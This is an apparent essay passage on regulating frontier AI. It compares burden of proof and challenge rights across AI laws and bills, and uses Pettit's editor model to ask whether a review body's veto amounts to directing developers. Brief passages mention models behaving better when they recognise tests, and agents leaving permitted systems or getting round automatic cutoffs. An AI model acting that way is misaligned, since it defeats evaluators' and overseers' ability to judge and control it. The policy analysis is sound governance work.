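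The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Placing evaluators in every company would be relatively expensive for small developers, unless the law exempted them. But a wait before using a much stronger model would mostly slow the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. The charge fits the leaked bill better, since Anthropic would gain from a rule that made its models hard to block. Even so, a company's motives don't show that its proposal is wrong. Congress could reduce the risk of capture by exempting small developers and having the government set the standards and appoint the evaluators, much as ARI recommends.

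### The laws and proposals compared

In the table, the developer bears the burden of proof where it needs approval, and the government bears it where it has to justify a block or a penalty. The last column is based on the assumption that Congress would leave the ordinary rules on suing federal agencies in place.

| Law or proposal | Who can start a challenge | Evidence | Standard | Burden of proof | Remedy | Who can challenge the regulator |
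|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models | Downstream companies, the scientific panel or the Commission | Complaints and alerts, then documents and tests | Breach of the Act, or a serious and substantiated concern | Commission | Corrections, fines, restriction, withdrawal or recall | The developer, in the Court of Justice |
| California's SB 53 | The attorney general; employees who suffer retaliation | Published frameworks, incident reports, staff disclosures | The law and the developer's own framework | Attorney general; partly the employer in retaliation cases | Up to $1 million per violation; orders protecting staff | The developer, by defending the case in court |
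| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The attorney general | Published frameworks and incident reports | The law and the developer's own framework | Attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | The developer, by defending the case in court |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | The new regulator | Independent evaluations | Danger, without binding safety standards | Government | Blocking the model | The developer, in court |
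| MONITOR Act | The regulator, which reviews each advanced model | Independent evaluations | The conditions for approval | Developer | No release without approval | The developer, and others with standing |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators; injured third parties | Government tests from inside the company | Government safety standards, or unacceptable danger | Developer to meet the standards, government to justify a block | Blocking, limits on growth in capabilities, compensation | The developer, in court |
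| Anthropic's circulated bill | The government | Evaluations by unlicensed evaluators | Imminent catastrophic risk | Government | A court order blocking the model | The developer, by opposing the order |
| Amodei's plan | The government | Risk assessments, outside tests, evaluators inside companies | Risky training, which a law would have to define | Depends on how Congress wrote the law | Blocking a training run; a wait of 60 to 90 days | Depends on how Congress wrote the law |

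Outsiders can start few of the challenges in these rows themselves. They have to persuade a public body to act for them, unless they are downstream companies in Europe, employees in retaliation cases, or injured third parties under the SAFE AI draft.

### What moving the burden of proof does

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Under MONITOR, a developer would have to satisfy the regulator before releasing a model, so the model would stay off the market if the evidence were unclear. Under Anthropic's bill, the developer could release the model in that situation, because the government would have to convince a judge to stop it.

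Suppose developers finish 100 advanced models. Tests show that 79 are clearly safe and one is clearly dangerous, but they can't settle the other 20, three of which are in fact dangerous. Whether the law requires approval before a release or a court order to stop one, the 79 would be released and the one stopped. Requiring approval would also hold back all 20 uncertain models, including 17 harmless ones, while requiring a court order would release all 20, including the three dangerous ones. If a dangerous model might kill a million people, holding back 17 harmless ones is clearly worth it. If it might cause a few million dollars of fraud, releasing all 20 is probably better, because the developer can pay compensation.

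METR's October review of Anthropic shows that the same findings can support opposite outcomes, depending on what must be proved and by whom. METR accepted that the risk was low, but not that Anthropic had ruled out misalignment. A regulator that required proof that misalignment had been ruled out would have had to refuse approval, while a government that had to prove imminent catastrophe would have had no case.

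US law already uses both approaches, one for drugs and the other for dietary supplements. Since 1962 a company has had to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. The maker of a dietary supplement usually needs no approval, and the government has to prove that the product is unsafe. In 1997 the Food and Drug Administration proposed limits on ephedra, a stimulant in weight-loss pills, but it did not ban ephedra supplements until 2004, after reports of many deaths. Requiring approval can also cause harm. In 1988 AIDS activists blockaded the agency's headquarters because dying people could not get experimental drugs.

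The main argument for putting the burden of proof on AI developers is that they have the evidence. If the government has to prove danger, it has less evidence to use in court when a developer runs fewer tests. Missing tests would instead count against a developer that had to prove safety. Disclosure laws reduce this problem, but a developer can't disclose results from tests it never ran.

The main argument against requiring developers to prove that their models are safe is that nobody knows how to do this for a very capable model. A regulator that took the requirement literally would approve nothing, and one that didn't would have enough discretion to favour companies it liked. A drug company can compare a few thousand patients with a control group, but an AI developer can't run a trial to find out whether its model would help cause a catastrophe. Test results may also be misleading, because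 a model that can distinguish tests from ordinary use may behave better during them.

The word "imminent" would also make Anthropic's bill hard to use against some of the risks that Anthropic itself warns about, even if the government had strong evidence. A judge could find the danger from a model serious but not imminent, because a criminal would still have to decide to misuse the model and succeed. Replacing "imminent" with "substantial" would help the government without moving the burden of proof.

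People can use a model while a court considers whether to block it, unless the judge suspends the release, but nobody can use a model while a regulator considers an application to release it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement for assessment before release constrains developers only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to keep up. It counts roughly five frontier companies. If each released six models a year and one team needed three weeks per model, the team would assess about 17 of the 30 in a year.

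Legislators would have to specify what happens to the other 13. Before 1962, a new drug could go on sale if the government did not object within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock. Thousands of children in other countries were born with severe deformities after their mothers took the drug. A similar deadline for AI models would protect developers from slow officials, but would make public safety depend on an overworked reviewer noticing the right problem in time.

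A compromise would shift the burden of proof as the evidence builds. The government could get a short suspension by showing a serious possibility of danger, and the developer would then have to answer the specific concern. The European Commission's emergency power can already be used on the basis of a preliminary finding. The suspension would need a firm end date, because a developer that releases models every few months could lose most of a model's commercial life to repeated extensions.

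The choice also affects who can challenge the regulator. People with standing can usually ask a court to review a US agency's approval, but usually not its failure to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using certain drugs for lethal injections, and it refused. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law, unless Congress has given them rules to apply.

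Under MONITOR, a group that thought a model unsafe could therefore try to challenge its approval, though proving a concrete injury would still be difficult. Under Anthropic's bill, the group would have no decision to challenge if the government never went to court. Congress could change this by requiring the regulator to answer a well-supported petition within a fixed time and give reasons, as the AI Office must when a national authority in Europe asks it to act.

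## Can a power to challenge stay short of a power to direct?

All three bills before Congress would let the government block a model, and a developer can fairly ask when a body with that power starts running the company. Svea Ekonomi's country manager had the same worry about the Finnish tribunal's influence over his company's credit criteria. The answer depends on whether someone can have real power over a decision without making it.

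### Authors and editors

In *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, the political philosopher Pettit (2002) thinks a power to challenge can stay short of a power to direct, and he uses a newspaper to explain how. A reporter writes an article, and an editor can reject it or ask for changes. In a democracy, citizens do both jobs. As voters, they collectively have the reporter's role in public policy, because they choose the people who propose it. As individuals and groups, they have the editor's role when they challenge a law or decision in court or before another impartial body.

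Each role guards against a different mistake. A government may overlook a policy it has good reason to adopt, which Pettit calls a false negative. Elections help here because parties compete to propose such policies. A government may also adopt a policy that serves only a faction, which is a false positive. Elections are less effective against false positives, since a majority can vote for its own interests and insiders can influence policy in private. People therefore need to be able to argue, with some prospect of success, that the reasons their community accepts as relevant don't support the policy.

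Editors influence a newspaper even when they change nothing. They have interventional control when they reject or amend an article, and inhibitory control when reporters leave something out because they expect the editor to object. Pettit adds virtual control, which editors have over every article because they could have stopped it, and which makes them share responsibility for it. If a review body let nine out of ten AI models through without comment, it would share responsibility for those nine, and the developers might have changed several of them beforehand to avoid an objection.

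Pettit concedes that editors who negotiate changes can end up looking like co-authors, but says everyone still knows who is the editor and who is the author. That is true of their job titles, but a developer cares about who decided what it may release. Newspaper editors are also a poor model of limited power, since most can reject an article because they dislike it. A review body is better compared to an editor who may reject an article only for breaking a style guide that someone else wrote.

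### Many checks and few vetoes

The criminologist Braithwaite argued in 1997 that writers on the separation of powers had focused too much on the state. Private companies also have power over people, and that power can be divided. The ideal, in a phrase that Cohen and Suzor quote, is "many semi-autonomous powers recursively checking one another". A semi-autonomous person or body is independent enough to do its job, but others can still check its work.

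In one of Braithwaite's examples, a drug company's quality manager makes an adverse finding, which the production manager can overrule only if the chief executive signs the decision. The quality manager does not run the factory, but the chief executive can't later deny knowing about the finding. People usually defend such checks as a deterrent, but Braithwaite also connects them with dialogue that appeals to people's sense of responsibility. A frontier developer could copy the arrangement by requiring its chief executive to sign any decision by a product team to overrule the safety team, and by showing the signatures to its auditors.

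The usual objection to dividing power is that nothing gets done. Thomas Hobbes wrote in the seventeenth century that "powers divided mutually destroy each other". Pettit (2024), in *Dispersing Power within the State*, thinks the United States suffers from this problem. Important measures fail because so many politicians can block a law, and each of them can blame the others. Pettit (2020), in *A republican dispersion of powers*, writes that people who need many votes for a law keep adding clauses to win them, which makes laws long and incoherent.

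He prefers the Australian system, in which the governing party writes almost all the laws and courts, agencies and campaigners can challenge them. Two countries provide little evidence, and he accepts that his explanation needs empirical testing.

Giving more bodies a veto can stop more dangerous AI models, but it can also stop more safe ones. Suppose five bodies examine every new model and any one of them can block its release. Each wrongly objects to 10 percent of safe models and misses half of the dangerous ones, and their errors are independent. A dangerous model then has a 3 percent chance of getting past all five (0.5⁵), compared with 50 percent with one body. But a safe model has only a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵), so the five would block 41 percent of safe models.

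It would be better to let all five bodies object but give only a sixth the power to block, after it has heard the evidence. Objections would still alert the sixth body to 97 percent of the dangerous models, and it could dismiss the mistaken objections to safe ones. The arrangement depends on the sixth body's judgement, so how lawmakers limit its power matters a great deal.

### The argument in steps

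The case for thinking that such a body need not become a director goes like this:

1. To direct a company is to choose the content of its decisions.
2. A review body only tests a decision against a standard that others set beforehand.
3. If the decision fails the test, the review body annuls it or sends it back, and the company decides again.
4. The review body has therefore not chosen the content of the company's decision, so a power to challenge need not create a director.

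Suppose a law prohibits the release of any model that gives untrained people substantial help in making a pathogen. A reviewer finds that a new model does this and annuls its release. The reviewer has ruled out that release, but the developer still decides whether to retrain the model, add a filter, restrict access to approved laboratories, or abandon the model.

Kavanagh, in *The Constitutional Separation of Powers*, discusses the general objection that one body can't check another without interfering in its work to some extent. Even if that is true, the interference can stop short of choosing what the other body does, which is all the argument is meant to show. This doesn't guarantee that it will stop short, because a badly designed review body could fail at any step of the argument.

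### Changing a decision before anyone reviews it

A developer that expects a review will adjust its plans in advance. The reviewer can then influence the content of a decision without issuing an order, so the definition of directing in step 1 looks too narrow. Pettit considers this standby control more important than actual intervention, because it makes the authorities censor themselves. A review body that rarely annuls a decision may therefore be very powerful.

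Whether a reviewer with a veto is in effect directing the developer depends on what the developer anticipates. Suppose the options for releasing a model run from 0, no release, to 10, open to all. The developer wants 9 and the reviewer wants 3, and each likes an option less the further it is from their preferred number. The developer makes one proposal, which the reviewer can accept or veto, and a veto means 0.

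The reviewer is three steps from both 0 and 6, so it accepts anything up to 6, assuming it accepts when it has no preference. The developer therefore proposes 6. The veto moves the release from 9 to 6 even though the reviewer never uses it.

Now suppose the law sets a limit of 8, and the reviewer may annul only proposals above it. The developer, who wants 9, proposes 8. The reviewer would still prefer 3 but cannot annul the proposal. A veto is just as drastic as before, yet the result is two steps closer to what the developer wants. The developer still gives up one step, but because of a limit set by lawmakers, not the reviewer. The two-step difference comes from restricting the reviewer's discretion over when to use the veto.

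To see whether a developer is anticipating a rule or a person, imagine giving the reviewer's job to somebody else:

| What the reviewer wants | Release under an open veto | Release under a legal limit of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 |

When reviewers have an open veto, the developer changes the release to suit each new reviewer, and so is to some extent working for whoever has the job. A clear limit affects the developer in the same way whoever enforces it, just as drivers slow down for a speed camera regardless of who maintains it. Self-censorship is therefore a good objection to open vetoes but a weak one to clear limits.

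The limit works only if somebody enforces it. A reviewer who wanted 5 would rather allow an unlawful release at 9 than stop it and end up at 0, because 9 is closer to 5. Lawmakers need to make enforcement a duty or let someone else bring the case.

A reviewer with an open veto has more influence when the developer is unsure what the reviewer wants. If the developer thinks the reviewer is equally likely to want 3 or 4, it can propose 6, which either reviewer would accept, or 8, which only the more lenient one would accept, and face an even chance of getting nothing. Most developers would propose 6, so a reviewer who wants 4 could get 6 instead of 8 by not revealing its views.

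Making the veto less drastic doesn't necessarily help the developer either. If a refusal left a small trial at level 2 in place, the reviewer would be only one step from what it wants, so it would accept nothing above 4. This is a simple version of a 1978 model by the economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal, in which officials propose a budget that voters can only accept or reject. Real releases can't be ranked on a single scale, so the numbers only illustrate the argument.

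### Standards that could mean almost anything

Step 2 assumes that the standard settles something, but some standards settle very little. Cohen and Suzor quote another scholar as calling the public interest an "empty vessel", which people can fill with whatever values they like. A law that let a reviewer annul any release "against the public interest" would give the reviewer a nearly unlimited veto.

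A vague limit can be even worse for the developer than an open veto. Suppose reasonable people could read the law as setting the limit anywhere from 4 to 9, and the reviewer must announce its reading and apply it. The reviewer, who wants 3, will choose 4. Under an open veto, the developer could get 6, because the reviewer liked 6 as much as no release. But announcing a limit of 4 commits the reviewer to annulling 5 and 6, so the developer has to propose 4, and the reviewer can say it is only applying the law.

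Every legal standard needs some interpretation, but the amount matters. If the wording could only mean 7 or 8 on a scale, replacing the reviewer would change the result by one step at most. Lawmakers can narrow a standard by specifying how to measure it, for example by how much a model improves untrained people's performance on a set laboratory task.

Precise standards miss dangers that nobody thought to measure, and developers can train their models to pass a known test. A sensible compromise would be to match the remedy to the precision of the standard. A reviewer could annul a release that failed a precise test, but could only require the developer to give reasons and reconsider if a release seemed to be against the public interest. The developer could still go ahead with something terrible after reconsidering, and only lawmakers could close that gap.

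### Repeated annulment

Sending a decision back, as in step 3, protects the developer only if the reviewer has to accept some of the alternatives. Otherwise it can leave the developer worse off. A reviewer with an open veto accepted 6 because the only alternative was no release. If the developer can revise its proposal after every refusal, the reviewer can reject 6, then 5, then 4, and wait for 3. The reviewer succeeds if it can wait longer than the developer, and a company with investors and rivals usually has less time than a public body. Under a clear limit of 8, if the reviewer annulled a 9, the developer would propose 8 and the reviewer would have to accept it.

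A reviewer that applies several clear standards can still produce the same effect by raising them one at a time. It might annul a release over weak security, then over missing tests for misuse, then over poor monitoring. Each ruling could be correct, but after the third the developer may offer whatever it thinks will satisfy the reviewer.

Since *Henderson v Henderson* (1843), English judges have expected each side to bring its whole case at once and not keep points back for a later lawsuit. Lawmakers could impose the same rule on the reviewer, requiring it to raise every objection it reasonably could in its first ruling. It could add another later only because of new facts or changes to the model.

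Sometimes only one option is lawful. If the law sets a limit that nobody knows how to meet for a very capable model, annulling the decision to release the model amounts to banning it. If the limit is clear, lawmakers chose that outcome, not the reviewer. But if the reviewer reaches it by reading a vague standard strictly, the reviewer has in effect directed the decision, even if it only ordered the developer to reconsider.

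### Delay

A reviewer can also influence a decision without giving a bad ruling. Suppose the limit is 8, but the reviewer can investigate any proposal for three months, and each month of delay is as bad for the developer as moving one step down the scale. A release at 8 would pass the investigation, but after the delay it would be worth the same to the developer as a release at 5 today. If the reviewer hints that it would not investigate a release at 5, the developer gains nothing by insisting on its right to release at 8.

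Although the reviewer has no discretion over the ruling, it gets a result closer to what it wants than it would with an open veto. Opponents of a building project use the same kind of pressure when they delay it through environmental review until investors leave.

Lawmakers can reduce this pressure by limiting how long an investigation can last. With a one-month limit, the developer would accept nothing below 7, and with a one-week limit, nothing much below 8. Lawmakers can also require a reviewer to have some evidence of a breach before it holds up a release, which would prevent it from threatening to investigate a plainly lawful proposal. Neither measure removes the pressure completely, because a developer in a hurry will concede something to avoid even a short delay.

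### Whoever writes the standard

If a limit of 8 produces a release at 8, whoever chose the limit has more power over the release than the reviewer does. The argument may then show only that the standard's author, rather than the reviewer, directs the release. This is the hardest objection to answer, because every improvement to the standard leaves the reviewer less discretion and gives the author more influence.

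The objection is right about where the power lies, but a limit still leaves choices. A developer under a limit of 8 can choose any level from 0 to 8, but would have no choice under a law requiring every release to be at exactly 6. But an official who can reset the limit for each company and model is directing those companies, even if the official calls every new number a standard. A rule that applies to all developers and stays the same for a few years gives its author much less control over any single release.

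John Trenchard, an early eighteenth-century English radical whom Pettit quotes, thought people were free only where magistrates "act by Rules prescribed them by the People" and were slaves where magistrates "choose their own Rules". On this view, an elected legislature should write the standard, rather than the reviewer or the developer. Voters can replace the legislature's members, which makes the voters authors again in Pettit's sense.

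Legislatures leave much of the detail to technical bodies. The EU expects civil-society groups to help write the standards and codes that explain the AI Act. But Cohen and Suzor point out that industry has long dominated such bodies, whose rules and customs favour established members. The two suggest allowing members to publish dissenting opinions and letting others compete for important posts such as the chair.

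Developers have even more influence under California's SB 53, where they write most of the framework that the state then enforces. In the model, the developer could set its own limit at 9, and the reviewer could enforce the law perfectly without changing anything. For frontier AI, weak standards written by developers currently seem a more serious problem than standard-setters who take over companies.

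### Conditions for a reviewer that does not direct

These objections suggest that a review body should, at a minimum, apply a clear standard that someone else wrote before the developer made its choice. For a large training run, the standard should be in place before the developer spends the money, because a later limit could make the investment worthless, and the threat of one would give whoever writes it a lot of influence. A fixed standard may not cover a danger that appears later. In that case, the reviewer should be able to publish a warning and ask lawmakers to change the standard, but it should not apply a new standard of its own to a finished decision.

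Reviewers should also give reasons. Cohen and Suzor observe that a body with an outright power of veto or removal has no formal incentive to explain itself. Their example is OpenAI's board, which gave no specific and persuasive reasons when it dismissed Sam Altman. In each ruling, reviewers should state the standard, the evidence, and what would have been enough to meet the standard. A good test of a ruling is whether the developer's engineers could fix the fault after reading it. Some rulings on biological risks will be too dangerous to publish in full, so the complete version should go to the developer and whoever hears appeals.

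A reviewer should normally send a decision back to the developer before cancelling it for good. The release can stay suspended in the meantime, so this need not put anyone in danger. Developers could abuse the rule by resubmitting almost the same model every month until the reviewer's staff gave up. To prevent that, it should be enough to require developers to state what they changed and to let the reviewer reject unchanged proposals without a full investigation.

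Time limits are harder to get right. A limit of one month protects developers from the pressure described above, but may not be long enough to test a complicated model. A reviewer that can extend its own deadline is hardly limited by it, but if nobody can extend the deadline, a developer gains by handing over its evidence on the last day. The clock should therefore stop while a developer is withholding something the reviewer has asked for, and any other extension should need a separate body's approval.

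That separate body could judge the case. *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice* (Waldron, 2013) distinguishes separating functions from dividing power and from checks and balances. If a company faced ten regulators that each investigated, accused and judged, power would be divided among them, but no regulator would have separated its functions. The separation is valuable because people who have spent six months building a case will find it hard to conclude that there isn't one. They may also share the preferences of the reviewer who wants 3, and a judge who did not choose the case has less reason to bend the standard to suit those preferences.

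American law does not require this separation. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a state medical board could investigate a doctor and then decide whether to suspend his licence. Under the AI Act, the European Commission investigates developers and also decides whether to fine them, although the Court of Justice can review the result. Combining the functions makes it easier to use scarce experts, but a separate judging body needs only a few technical advisers of its own to question what the investigators tell it.

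Finally, people need a way to appeal the reviewer's decisions. A developer should be able to argue that the reviewer misread a limit of 8 as 5. Those who asked for a review should be able to appeal if the reviewer refuses to enforce the limit, as the reviewer who wanted 5 would. But the appeal body then needs a checker, and that checker needs another. Braithwaite's idea helps because powers that check one another don't need a final checker at the top. A court can overrule the reviewer, a legislature can change the standard the court applies, and voters can replace the legislature.

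All this assumes that the developer can't get rid of the reviewer. Cohen and Suzor describe the poor record of companies' own ethics boards in this respect. Google closed its AI ethics board after employees objected to some of the members. Many members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned when the company failed to consult them about plans for armed drones in schools. Twitter dissolved its safety council after a change of owner. Cohen and Suzor suggest that the law could require companies to have such posts, and that shareholders or independent committees could fill them.

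Protecting reviewers from dismissal also makes it harder to remove bad ones. The law could allow dismissal for misconduct or for repeatedly missing deadlines, but not for an unwelcome ruling. Someone other than the developer should decide whether the grounds for a dismissal are valid.

### When challenge is not enough

Even a review body that met all these conditions would sometimes act too late. Annulling a decision does little good once the harm can't be undone, for example after a developer has published a model's weights. Such a release needs review beforehand, which means the developer needs permission.

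Requiring permission gives the reviewer more power, but it need not let the reviewer direct the developer's work. A building inspector can refuse plans for an unsafe bridge without designing a better one. Likewise, a developer that needs permission still decides what to build and submit, provided the review has a clear standard and a deadline. But if the danger is so great that no known safeguard would meet any sensible standard, somebody has to decide whether anyone may build such a model at all. An elected legislature should make that decision openly instead of leaving it to a reviewer one model at a time.

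AI agents can also act faster than anyone can hear a case. By the time OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach, it had been over for weeks. Stock exchanges have a similar problem with sudden crashes and solve it with automatic rules. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, US exchanges usually stop trading for 15 minutes without anyone having to argue for a halt first.

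Lawmakers could likewise require developers to cut off an agent automatically when it tries to leave the systems it has permission to use. People could challenge the rule before it took effect, and could later ask whether it had worked properly. This fits Pettit's account, since editors also publish guidelines so that they have fewer articles to correct. An automatic rule will still miss whatever its authors did not foresee, and a capable agent might find a way around it.

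A power to challenge decisions is least useful when the danger comes from inaction. Suppose criminals steal a model and use it to attack hospitals. The developer never chose to release the model, so there is no decision to annul. Somebody has to tell data centres to close the criminals' accounts, get hospitals to repair their software, and make other developers share what they know about the attack. A court could order an organisation to carry out an existing legal duty, but it couldn't draw up the emergency plan.

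Pettit calls a failure to act a false negative, and he leaves those to authors. Some critics think this gives the public too small a part. *Freedom and political form* argues that his theory leaves out "the people" as an actor that can transform society. That seems too strong a description of his view, since voters can choose a government with a new programme, but it is a fair warning about relying on review. A public that could only object to developers' plans could stop some bad releases but could not start a public research programme on AI safety or negotiate a treaty.

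In an emergency, then, someone has to be in command, and the right to challenge has to apply to that person's orders. Rome, whose divided constitution Pettit often uses as an example, did something like this. A consul could appoint a dictator for a particular crisis, traditionally for no more than six months. The limit held for a long time, but Julius Caesar had himself made dictator for life in 44 BC.

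An official with emergency power over AI companies could issue orders that expire after, say, 14 days unless a court renews them. The official would have to give reasons, which the companies and others affected could contest. The body that reviews ordinary releases should not hold this power, because a developer appealing an emergency order would then be appealing to the people who issued it.
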